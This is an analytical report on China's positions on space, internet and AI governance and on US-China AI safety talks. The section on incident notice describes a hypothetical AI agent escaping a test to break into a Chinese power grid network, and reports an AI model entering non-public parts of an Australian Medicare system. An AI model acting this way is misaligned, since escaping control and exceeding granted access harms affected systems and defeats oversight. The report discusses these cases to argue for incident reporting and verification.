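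China controls satellite television mainly by regulating the dishes that receive it. Under the broadcasting regulator's rules, which date from 1994 and were last revised in 2021, any institution may apply to receive domestic channels by satellite. Only certain kinds may apply for foreign channels, such as large, high-ranking bodies in education, research, news or finance. State security officers can inspect dishes electronically to check that nobody is using them to endanger national security.

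Satellite internet is harder to control because it carries messages in both directions and can bypass the Great Firewall. A user in Shanghai with a terminal for Starlink, the satellite network run by the American company SpaceX, could connect through a satellite to a ground station in another country, so the traffic would never reach the Firewall's filters. In a 2026 survey of the field, Bai, Zhao and colleagues at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies list the impact on cyber sovereignty among the main risks of satellite internet.

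Chinese rules that took effect on 1 June 2025 are meant to prevent this by regulating services that link phones and other devices directly to satellites. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Management Regulations for Terminal Device Direct Satellite Service*, companies must use approved satellite systems, send traffic through gateways in China and keep the data there. They need a licence, and a further one to transmit television or other audiovisual material. The rules also impose strict content-moderation duties (MLex, 2025). In effect, the government is extending the Firewall to satellites by requiring every lawful connection to pass through gateways in China.

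The authorities have enforced the ban on unapproved services even at sea. China in Space's *China Lodges Informal Complaint Against Starlink, U.S. Commercial Satellite Constellations* reports that officials seized Starlink equipment from a foreign ship near the port of Ningbo because the crew hadn't turned it off before entering Chinese jurisdiction. But China accepts the technology itself, and under guidelines issued in August 2025 it expects more than 10 million people to be using direct satellite connections on their phones by 2030 (CGTN, 2025).

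### China's complaints about Starlink

China first complained about Starlink for safety reasons. In 2021 it told the UN that Starlink satellites had twice come so close to its space station that the station had to move. The United States replied that it had not estimated a significant probability of collision.

By December 2025 the complaint was much broader. At an informal meeting of Security Council members that Russia called on low-orbit satellites, China's representative accused Starlink of crowding orbits and radio frequencies, and "a certain country" of using commercial satellites for military reconnaissance and battlefield communications. The representative also said that some satellite networks infringe other countries' sovereignty by providing signals over their territory without a licence, and mentioned terrorists, separatists and online fraud gangs in Africa and Asia as examples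 of the harm.

Under the Outer Space Treaty, China can't object to a satellite passing overhead, so it objects to unlicensed service in the territory below. It uses Article VI of the treaty to hold the United States responsible for SpaceX. On this reasoning, if SpaceX served users in a country that had banned it and Washington did nothing, both would be in breach.

Other governments accept part of this. Russia's representative told the meeting that a board of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, had found in 2023 that importing Starlink terminals into Iran was illegal. Greece praised satellite internet for helping Ukraine defend itself, but supported states' right to protection from "illegal interference" through such systems. France questioned Russia's motives for holding the meeting. States have a well-established right to license radio services on their own territory, so this is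 one of China's less controversial claims about sovereignty. It is still politically difficult because people in Iran used the terminals to organize protests as well as to evade the law.

Similar complaints can be made about Chinese companies. In 2023 the United States sanctioned the Chinese firm Spacety, accusing it of supplying satellite images to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. China is also building two large satellite networks, Guowang and Qianfan. It has filed plans with the ITU for more than 200,000 satellites, compared with about 45,000 for Starlink, according to *China's Space Diplomacy Around the World* (Bridenback, Cooney et al., 2026), a University of Washington student report. The ITU reserves frequencies and orbits for whoever files first, so China is competing for the same resources it accuses Starlink of taking. However, a filing costs far less than a satellite,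 and most of the planned satellites may never be launched.

China and Russia may have a better chance of changing the rules on satellite signals than those on weapons. Every UN member is a party to the ITU's Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that governments revise every few years. According to *Risks and Challenges Emanating from Uncontrolled Use of Low Earth Orbit Satellites* (2025), by Russia's Permanent Mission to the UN, the problem of satellite operators bypassing national regulators is on the agenda for the next revision conference, which China will host in Shanghai in 2027.

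## Do the three cases show one logic, and what explains it?

In outer space, internet and AI governance, China wants the UN to be the main forum and developing countries to have more influence, but the rules it seeks differ. It wants a binding treaty on space weapons but mostly supports general principles on AI. China's wish to protect Party rule best explains why it won't negotiate over what people in the country may read. Rivalry with the United States better explains why its other positions differ from field to field.

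### One white paper on three fields

Chinese officials themselves treat the three fields as a group. In the fourth chapter of its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's State Council Information Office calls outer space, cyberspace and AI "new territories of global governance" and makes the same demands for all three: every country should take part, the UN should have a pivotal role, and developing countries should have more say. The office also says that rules written by blocs of countries can't replace universally accepted norms, and that nobody may use such rules as an excuse for "sanctioning and suppressing other nations".

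The last demand connects international rules to sanctions. Suppose a group of Western governments agreed on a standard for safe AI, and the United States then stopped selling chips to companies that didn't meet it. China would object to the standard because it had no part in writing it, and to the chip restriction because it was based on that standard.

After this shared introduction, the chapter has a separate part on each field. Two headings in the part on cyberspace contain the phrase "cyber sovereignty", but the word "sovereignty" doesn't appear in the parts on space and AI. Its absence doesn't mean China has dropped the idea, because states can't claim sovereignty over space, and the part on AI covers only military uses, since this is an arms control paper. China's papers on civilian AI do mention sovereignty. The government also makes related claims without using the word, objecting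 to anyone using commercial space activities to intervene in other countries' wars or "internal affairs" and defending every country's right to develop AI for peaceful purposes.

The government is most open about political threats in the part on cyberspace. It writes that no country should use information technology to spread disinformation, promote "peaceful evolution" or instigate "color revolutions". Peaceful evolution is the Party's name for a supposed Western plan to end communist rule gradually, without war. Color revolutions are mass protests that bring down a government, as in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. The parts on space and military AI contain no such warning.

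China is more willing to apply the law of war to AI than to cyberspace. It accepts that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law, but keeps its "prudent approach" to applying the law of armed conflict online. The section on space doesn't cover this subject. One possible reason is that an armed drone is obviously a weapon, while governments still disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks. Accepting the law for AI also constrains China little as long as each army judges its own compliance.

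None of the three parts proposes a way for countries to check on one another. China describes its own openness in space, where it registers satellites, warns of re-entries and possible collisions, and opens launch sites to the public. In cyberspace it wants to get better at identifying attackers itself. For military AI it favours a "quality control system", which each country would apparently run for itself.

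### The three fields compared

The table combines the white paper with China's wider record of proposals and votes.

| | Outer space | Internet | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main forum | UN disarmament bodies; the ITU for satellite signals | UN, now through the Global Mechanism | UN, with WAICO alongside it |
| Legal form | Binding treaty on weapons | Voluntary norms, with new treaties later; signed the UN cybercrime convention | Mostly voluntary principles; a narrow ban on some autonomous weapons |
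| Verification | Left to a later protocol | No international checks on what states do | No international checks on states; common standards for testing large models |
| Role of companies | Governments answer for what their companies do | Companies take part, but governments lead | Companies take part, but governments lead; foreign suppliers obey local law |
| What China protects at home | Nuclear deterrent, anti-satellite missiles, control over satellite signals | Control over information and data | Control over chatbots' answers, freedom to develop military AI |
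| Whom the rules would constrain most | The United States, which plans interceptors in orbit | Foreign platforms, foreign police and American-based institutions | Foreign AI suppliers and governments that restrict chip exports |

Legal form varies too much across the three cases for them to share a general preference for or against treaties. China's approach can vary even within one field. Hung cites earlier research finding that China favoured multilateral arrangements for its space station and bilateral ones for the Moon. Verification varies much less, since China hasn't proposed a detailed scheme for foreigners to check its conduct in any of the three cases.

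China holds governments more responsible for their companies in space than in AI. In December 2025 its representative told an informal Security Council meeting that a country which fails to supervise its satellite companies "must and should also bear responsibility", according to the United Nations transcript. China hasn't proposed a similar rule for AI, which would make Beijing responsible if a Chinese chatbot broke Indonesian law. Its 2023 AI initiative puts the duty to obey local law on the supplier. The difference is partly legal, because the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for their companies and no AI treaty does. The difference also suits China, whose AI companies have many foreign users but whose satellite companies are far behind SpaceX.

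The last row of the table shows who would probably have to change most, usually an American company or the American government. But the PPWT, the Chinese-Russian draft treaty on space weapons, would also stop China from putting weapons in orbit, and the cybercrime convention gives China the same duties as every other member.

### Hung's study of official texts

Hung tested whether China's official language about the internet has carried over to AI. The study covers Chinese- and English-language texts published on Chinese government websites up to 21 November 2023, including republished state media articles. For a baseline, Hung searched American government websites with the same keywords. Removing duplicates and irrelevant results left 689 texts.

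The method, topic modelling, uses software to find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. If "sovereignty", "security" and "national" keep appearing together, the software groups them as a topic. It does this without using the words' meanings, so Hung read the ten documents in which each topic was most prominent before naming it. Hung chose a version of the method that allows topics to be related, since a text about sovereignty is often also about security.

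Hung built 18 models, two for each combination of subject (internet governance, cyber sovereignty or AI) and group of texts (Chinese-language, English-language Chinese or American). One model in each pair used whole documents, and the other used only the sentences that contained a keyword, plus the sentences before and after. The extracts were useful because government speeches often mention the internet only briefly.

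The study had four hypotheses:

- China's official language on internet governance puts the state at the centre.
- It stresses the participation of developing countries.
- China is extending its view of internet governance to AI.
- China has instead adopted Western liberal language on both subjects.

Hung concludes that the results support the first three and contradict the fourth. Chinese texts on the internet linked sovereignty closely to security, and one topic concerned Party branches inside internet companies. The American texts mostly criticized China's model or defended the multistakeholder one. On AI, the Chinese texts focused on ethics, data security, generative AI and equal participation in rule-making.

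The evidence for the third hypothesis is weaker than for the first two because sovereignty did not form a topic in the Chinese texts on AI. Hung infers the connection from related themes, such as national security, equality between states and cooperation among governments. The inference is reasonable, but many governments that reject China's view of the internet also want secure AI and a say in the rules.

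Hung chose the United States as the baseline because its approach to both subjects was unusually liberal, so Chinese texts were almost certain to look more concerned with state authority by comparison. A comparison with India or France would better show whether the language is distinctively Chinese. Hung also found a prominent Chinese text in favor of including companies, technical communities and individual citizens in internet governance, and treated it as a probable outlier. But China's 2023 AI initiative contains similar language, so the text may not be an outlier.

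The collection ended about five weeks after China published that initiative, so it leaves out the 2025 Action Plan, WAICO's founding and the 2026 position paper on digital sovereignty. Hung excluded military technology and did not study space. The study measures what officials write rather than what they do. It is good evidence that China's official language about the internet centred on the state by 2023, and moderate evidence that the same outlook was spreading to AI.

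### Protecting Party rule

The argument that China mainly wants to protect Party rule starts from the doctrine that political security comes first. A government that believes this will want to control what people read. Foreign criticism makes this control harder to maintain, and foreign technology can bypass it. International rules that give each state full authority over its own networks and AI would help with both problems.

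Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, makes a strong version of this argument. Wang finds that a series of Chinese AI plans and joint statements share the same emphasis on state authority and the same omissions. For example, the 2025 Action Plan calls for protecting privacy but doesn't address freedom of expression or access to information.

Wang also thinks China's aims go beyond defending itself. In Uganda, developers adapted a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to make a chatbot in local languages. Wang cites the China Media Project, a research group, which found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Wang sees the spread of Chinese AI and Chinese rules as part of an effort to strengthen the Party at home and authoritarian government abroad.

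If preserving Party rule is the main motive, China should be least flexible about rules that affect political information, and fairly relaxed about binding agreements that don't. Its choice between the two cybercrime conventions fits this pattern, since it signed the one that makes foreign police go through the Chinese government. China should also hold its own companies to the same controls as foreign ones, because a Chinese app that spreads forbidden news is as dangerous to the Party as an American one. And it should hesitate to release technology it can't supervise afterwards.

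This motive gives no clear reason to support or oppose a ban on weapons in orbit. Arguing that a ban on American interceptors protects the Party, because military weakness would endanger it, would leave almost nothing that could count against the explanation, since any policy that made China stronger would then count as evidence for it.

### Resisting American dominance

Chinese officials and scholars describe the motive differently. They say the United States and its allies wrote the rules of the internet while China was poor, and now want to write the rules of AI too, while withholding the chips that other countries need. In October 2025 a Chinese consul general in Russia, whom Wang quotes, accused some Western countries of using their technological monopolies to build a "moat".

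*China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026) gives a milder version. Xiao, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, cites a UN scientific panel's warning that the divide between countries is increasingly about who can shape AI's future, not only who can use it. Xiao argues that governance shouldn't become a tool for containing another country's technology, and adds that for many developing countries, uses of AI in areas such as healthcare and farming are often more pressing than debates about the most advanced models.

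Hung supports this account by arguing that China could have demanded more influence simply because of its economic size. Instead it asks for all developing countries to have more say, which would oblige it to share any influence it won. The argument applies well to WAICO, where other members can outvote China. It is less convincing for bodies that work by consensus, because adding more countries does not reduce China's power to block a decision.

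A government with this motive would share technology freely and object to restrictions on it, whoever imposed them. It would also accept limits on itself as long as the United States accepted the same ones. Xiao's article lists rules that keep data inside a country, along with export controls on chips, among the barriers that create new digital divides. But China has such data rules, and three months after the article appeared it proposed export controls on its own AI.

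### Bargaining like other powers

Like most powerful states, China may also just want rules that bind its rivals more than itself. Basu writes that "like any leading power" China wants global AI rules to mirror its own, and compares this with the way the United States shaped internet governance to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies.

On this view, Chinese officials choose the argument that suits China's position in each field. They would want strict, binding rules where a rival has the advantage, and vague or voluntary ones where China is strong or expects to be. Their principles would also change when China's position changed. On space weapons, officials make it fairly plain that they want to restrain the United States. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, accused a "certain country" of seeking dominance in space and of planning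 to deploy anti-missile weapons there under the American Golden Dome programme.

An analyst can find some Chinese interest behind almost any decision after the fact, so this explanation is useful only if it accounts for details that the other two leave open.

### Space weapons and satellite networks

The PPWT is a binding treaty that has little to do with censorship, so Party rule doesn't explain why China proposed it. Bargaining and resistance to American dominance both do, because the treaty would stop the United States from putting interceptors in orbit. Bargaining fits better, because the treaty would let China keep its ground-based missiles, which a government that opposed dominance on principle would presumably limit as well.

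A Chinese official could reasonably reply that a weaker country needs such missiles to offset a stronger one's satellites. But that reply makes it almost impossible to tell resisting dominance from ordinary bargaining in this case.

China's position on satellite networks is a better test. On weapons, China objects that norms of responsible behaviour are too subjective and asks for a treaty instead. But at the December 2025 meeting on Starlink, its representative supported "developing relevant codes of conduct" through the UN. China can defend the difference, since a code would only add detail to the Outer Space Treaty. The difference also matches China's interests, because a code would most affect SpaceX, which has by far the largest network.

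A strict code could hurt China in one respect. China in Space notes that China's Guowang network operates at about 1,100 kilometres, where a dead satellite can remain for decades. SpaceX announced in January 2026 that it was moving almost half of its Starlink satellites to lower orbits, from which dead ones fall much sooner. If China supported a short limit on how long dead satellites may stay in orbit, that would be evidence against the bargaining explanation, because the rule would be harder on Guowang than on Starlink.

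China's claims to orbits and frequencies also look more like bargaining than concern for developing countries. *Orbital geopolitics*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes Beijing's argument that Starlink's rapid growth could block developing countries from space. Yet China's own large filings with the ITU could also hinder those countries, because anyone who later wants overlapping frequencies has to coordinate with the earlier applicant, according to the trade website New Space Economy. If Kenya planned its own network in 2030, it might have to negotiate with Chinese applicants as well as SpaceX.

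The filings may be partly defensive. MERICS reports that Chinese planners fear "orbital containment" by the United States, and that Starlink's usefulness in Ukraine surprised the Chinese military. China is also struggling to use the rights it already has. By MERICS's count, Guowang and Qianfan would have to launch more than 2,600 satellites within about a year to keep their full frequency rights, after launching only 180 in 2025. Defensive filings still obstruct latecomers as much as aggressive ones do.

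### Satellite internet at home

China's domestic regulation of satellite internet supports the Party-rule explanation. Its 2025 rules on direct satellite connections require local gateways and data processing from both Chinese and foreign providers, according to Digital Policy Alert. If Beijing only wanted to weaken SpaceX, it could exclude foreign networks and leave Chinese ones alone. The rules also cover people who make, sell or use devices that connect to satellites, according to *Regulations for Direct Connection of Terminal Devices to Satellite Services*, a summary by the German testing company TÜV Rheinland.

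TechRadar's *China calls for satellite broadband to face real-time censorship* reports that an earlier draft would have required real-time censorship. A state-owned Chinese network doesn't weaken China's position against the United States, but it could carry forbidden news past the Great Firewall. A government that wants to maintain censorship therefore has reason to regulate it as strictly as a foreign one.

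The requirement for official approval favours Chinese companies, so commercial protection may be a second motive. That motive doesn't explain why the approved companies have to follow the same rules on gateways and data.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for the Party-rule explanation. China supports open-source AI in its international proposals, and its companies publish many of their best models. A government concerned above all with control would be wary of such releases, because it can't supervise the models once people abroad have downloaded them.

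Wang argues that the downloads spread Chinese censorship, as in Uganda. This effect is real, but it doesn't show that Beijing encourages the releases for that purpose. China's standard for chatbots doesn't call for gentler answers about Uganda's government. Those answers may be a side effect of training a model to be careful about politics in general, or may come from the developers who adapted it. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to publish their models, which is to win users who might otherwise choose American ones.

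Open releases fit the claim about development, since a university with little money can use the models without paying a foreign company for each answer. They also fit bargaining, because a country that is behind can gain users by giving away what its rival sells. As China catches up, a government committed to sharing should keep releasing its best models, while one that is mainly bargaining should start to hold them back.

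The export controls proposed in October 2026 give some support to the bargaining explanation, though the automatic licence for open releases weakens that support. If Beijing began to refuse licences once Chinese models led the world, it would be much harder to believe that it supports open AI for the sake of developing countries.

Control of information can also conflict with other national aims, and Beijing resolves the conflict differently at home and abroad. At home, it lets satellite internet and chatbots grow but requires companies to build in censorship. Abroad, it has so far accepted the loss of control that comes with open models, probably because foreign users matter less to the Party's survival than Chinese ones.

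### How China came to call space a "global commons"

China's official wording has also changed with its rivalry with the United States. Freeman recounts in *The impact of US-China strategic competition on the idea of space* that China used to reject the term "global commons", which means an area that no state owns and all may use. Beijing believed that the United States and its allies used the term to reinforce American dominance and limit Chinese claims at sea.

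Between 2020 and 2024, the United States and China exchanged positions on calling outer space a global commons. In April 2020, President Trump declared in an executive order that the United States did not view space as a global commons. That December, the English version of a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson's remarks listed space among the "global public domains". Fu (2024) called outer space a global commons in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*.

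Freeman thinks the American rejection left the term "up for grabs" and allowed China to present itself as the defender of shared access to space. The order of events fits this account but doesn't prove that China adopted the term because the United States rejected it. The term also suits Xi's older slogan about a common destiny for humanity, so China might have adopted it anyway.

The practical effect was small, since both countries remained parties to the treaty that forbids states from owning space. The episode is therefore better evidence of how China chooses its arguments than of what rules it would accept. Still, it makes it harder to treat every Chinese statement of principle as fixed doctrine.

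### Other powers also guard their sovereignty

One objection is that China's attachment to sovereignty may not need a special explanation. The United States also rejects international control of its AI. *Written Testimony of Grace Koh* (2026), from a US Senate hearing on the 2027 radio conference, describes countries' sovereignty over their own radio spectrum as a simple fact. Freeman reports that in 2025 the acting head of NASA spoke of reaching the Moon first to "claim that for America".

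Democracies outside the West make similar claims. India in particular wants the 2027 conference to stop people from using satellite terminals in countries that haven't licensed them, according to Alta Grove. It dealt with unlicensed Starlink service on its own territory in 2021. In July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes India and Brazil, declared that "digital sovereignty and the right to development" were central to AI governance. China first put digital sovereignty to the UN as a separate principle a year later.

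Governments also changed their views of sovereignty to suit their position long before China became a space power. Freeman describes how the Soviet Union at first wanted countries to control the space above them as they control their airspace, then moved towards free passage after its satellite Sputnik flew over other countries in 1957. American companies now worry about similar bargaining. In Via Satellite's *China’s Home Field Advantage at WRC-27 Worries US Operators* (2026), executives warn about China's influence as host of the 2027 conference, and want Washington to win over allies and push for changes to how the conference works.

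The objection is largely right about military AI and radio signals. Like China, the United States declined to endorse the 2026 declaration on military AI, though it has no ruling communist party to protect. China's position on unlicensed satellite service is close to India's.

The objection is weaker for political information, where Party rule explains the reach of Chinese censorship better than it explains why China censors at all. Basu notes that democracies such as India and Indonesia also block websites and shut down the internet, so censorship by itself isn't peculiar to one-party states. But Indian and Indonesian voters can replace the government that ordered a shutdown. China's chatbot rules forbid content that challenges the political system itself, and no legal opposition could win an election and relax them.

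## What kind of AI safety agreement could China accept?

China could probably accept an agreement with the United States to define terms jointly, report serious AI incidents and compare methods of testing models. It would be much more reluctant to limit training or let foreigners inspect its models, though its record under other treaties suggests that it wouldn't refuse every kind of inspection. The two governments' talks on AI are the best current test of what China would accept. By early December 2026, these had produced a dialogue and a planned channel for reporting incidents, but no public rules for using it.

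### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese Foreign Ministry led China's delegation, and White House and State Department officials led the American one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the May 2026 newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since Geneva.

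After Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it didn't say what the dialogue would cover. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, such as criminals or terrorist groups. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a wider agenda, in which the two countries would compete to be safer and "check brakes before setting off".

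Bessent expected the talks to begin within eight weeks, but they took four months to start. On 20 September the two countries' trade negotiators met for about eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, and that the two sides left chip export controls out of the AI talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The Commerce Ministry named Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the leads, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026).

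Moving the AI safety talks from diplomats to trade negotiators put higher-ranking officials in charge, but it also tied the talks to tariffs. If the tariff truce collapsed, the AI talks might stop too. Neither Bessent nor He runs an agency that tests models or commands weapons, so other officials would have to work out most of the details.

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and he and Trump confirmed the plan.

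### What each government said about the agreement

The Chinese and U.S. governments agree on the basic terms of their AI dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits and hold its next round in November, and that the two sides would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had published much the same terms.

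The US and Chinese governments use different names for the subject. The White House said the two leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also noted. Xinhua used "artificial intelligence", and the Foreign Ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference matters little for talks, but a binding agreement would have to define which systems it covered.

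American officials also described a fuller agenda. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The official Chinese account of the 24 September talks, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), is more general and does not list these subjects. In it, Xi says the two countries should each develop their strengths rather than guard against each other, prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control.

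In *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”*, a commentary for the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, Lü Ningsi (2026) considered this difference normal. In Lü's view, American officials want measurable results to show voters, while Chinese officials stress principles and avoid committing to details too early. Lü also expected that China's insistence on sovereignty and its right to develop would affect how the agreement worked in practice.

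On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether China's position had changed. The reporter said that China had long wanted broad, multilateral AI governance, including ethical rules, but that the new arrangement seemed closer to the American preference for a limited one about safety and alerts. The reporter also asked whether a bilateral mechanism was enough to govern AI globally (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026).

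The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered neither question directly. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel, then said China was willing to keep talking to the United States and called the dialogue "an important pathway" for developing AI for good, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In this reply, the bilateral talks are an addition to the UN process. China has acted similarly before, making the Lima statement and the 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft directly with Washington while asking for UN rules on the same broad subjects.

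### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Two days earlier, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the AI round, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, doesn't mention the AI round. Officials may have held it alongside the summit, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced it. Neither government has published an outcome document from a November round.

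Bessent did report one result after returning to Washington. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

These are two different promises. A ship's defences that automatically shoot down an incoming missile might break a rule covering any military decision, but probably not one covering only major military actions. The first rule would also go far beyond the ban on autonomous weapons that China has proposed at the UN. The Chinese account includes only Xi's general call to ensure that AI "always" remains under human control, with no mention of the military. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in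 charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is therefore weaker evidence than the Lima statement, which both governments published.

In Shenzhen the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call "constructive strategic stability", and are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Possible commitments, from least to most intrusive

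The table ranks six commitments by how much each would intrude on a country's internal affairs. The last column is a judgment based on Chinese statements and China's record with other agreements.

| Commitment | What a government would have to do | Would China accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Agree on what words such as "incident" mean | Very likely |
| Incident notice | Tell a rival when something has gone wrong | Yes in principle; details open |
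| Common tests | Reveal some of its testing methods, and perhaps its results | Likely for methods, less so for results |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors | Restrict its own companies | Likely if each country writes its own rules |
| Limits on training | Give up models it could have built | Unlikely while China is behind |
| Inspection | Admit foreigners to data centres or let them examine models | Unlikely soon; possible for civilian sites |

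Chinese experts have been more specific than officials about the first four. Their views aren't government policy, but some of these experts have close contact with officials and help shape the debate. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), called a sweeping agreement with the United States "unrealistic" in May 2026 and proposed technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises, talks on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange testing methods and incident reports on equal terms. The newsletter article summarizing their proposals listed none for inspections or limits on training.

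Unofficial dialogues have gone further. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have brought together Chinese and American experts on AI and national security since 2019, and have worked on a shared glossary. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That September, participants in the same series of dialogues met in Venice and called for research into how states could verify safety claims made by developers and by each other. Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist and Turing Award winner, supported both statements. Experts can explore such ideas because their signatures don't commit Beijing to anything. Some of this work has since turned to the official talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports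 that in October 2026 speakers at Brookings discussed practical steps for those talks.

### Incident notice and common tests

If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack by the American government. Xiao Qian warned of this kind of mistake. American officials could quickly call to explain the intrusion and help the engineers stop it.

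For this to work, the American company has to notice the escape and tell its government, and the government has to be willing to admit it to China. The first two steps might not happen. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics system, and the Australian government learned of this only in September. China has an advantage here because its rules already require network operators to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours.

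The governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. If the threshold were very low, officials would get so many alerts that they ignored them. A very high threshold might exclude the Medicare case, in which OpenAI found no sign that anyone's personal records had been accessed. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. EconoTimes also notes that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel.

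Notification fits China's view of sovereignty well, since each government decides what to report, without outside checks. That discretion is also its main weakness, because a government might stay silent about an accident at a military laboratory, which could be the most dangerous kind.

For common tests, the two countries could exchange descriptions of their methods, run the same tests at home and compare results, or test each other's models. China has called for global standards for assessing large models, so it would struggle to object to the mildest of these options. Cai's condition was that the United States must not act alone in writing the framework for assessing risks and reviewing technology, and then expect China to be "folded passively" into it. Cai probably had in mind something like the American government's tests of DeepSeek, which included a check for Chinese Communist Party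 narratives.

Chinese testers would have more to gain than American ones from an agreement to test each other's models. Americans can already download many of the best Chinese models and test them without permission, but the leading American models are closed and their developers don't offer them in China. Detailed results could also help an attacker, for example by showing which software flaws a model can exploit. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings expects cooperation to start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

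### Dangerous models and non-state actors

Both governments say they want to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of criminals and terrorists. Bessent gave this as the purpose of the talks in May, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry used a similar argument for its proposed export controls in October.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which China voted for in 2004, is a possible template. It requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups, but it lets each state write its own and does not provide for inspections. An AI version could require China and the United States to stop companies from releasing models that give amateurs serious help with a biological weapon. Beijing would enforce this on DeepSeek and Washington on OpenAI, so neither government would regulate the other's companies.

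Open-weight models are the difficult part, because a serious agreement would have to ban some releases. Chinese companies publish more of their best models than American companies do, so a ban would affect them more. Cai warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. China would probably agree to block a narrow class of models proven to be dangerous, but not to a general limit on open releases that mainly protected American companies from competition.

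### Limits on training

A limit on training would bar companies from building models above a certain size or capability until they could show the models were safe. Some Chinese scientists are open to a similar limit. In October 2025 Yao signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

The government's position is very different. In September 2026, Beijing dismissed American appeals to slow down, and its claim that every country has an equal right to develop AI is hard to reconcile with a ceiling on development. A limit near the level of today's best models would also tend to preserve the American lead, which Chinese officials would see as a form of containment.

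China's behaviour on nuclear testing suggests that it could become more willing to accept a limit on AI models. It finished the series of tests it wanted, the last announced one in July 1996, and signed the test ban treaty that September. If Chinese models caught up with American ones, a limit would disadvantage China less and might even protect its position. China already accepts technical thresholds in principle, since its proposed export controls include one for model size.

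Each country would also need to know that the other wasn't secretly training a larger model. Satellite images can show large data centres and hint at how much power they use, but they can't show what the chips are computing. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to check that the snapshots matched the record. Inspectors wouldn't have to watch every calculation, but they would need access to the chips, and the chips would need software that both governments trusted.

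That trust is missing. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American politicians called for tracking features in exported chips. Even with that trust, monitoring that relied on American chips would miss a growing share of Chinese computing, because China is building up its own chip industry.

### China's record on inspection

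China has accepted hundreds of international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined as an original member when the treaty took effect in 1997. Members declare certain chemicals and factories, and inspectors from the treaty organization in The Hague visit the declared sites, including ordinary commercial plants.

The convention also lets any member request a much more intrusive "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member's territory at short notice. The host can cover equipment and remove secret papers from view, but has no right to refuse the inspection outright. No country has ever requested one, so China has never had to show whether it would comply. During the negotiations, China was wary of the idea because a rival could use such inspections for spying or harassment.

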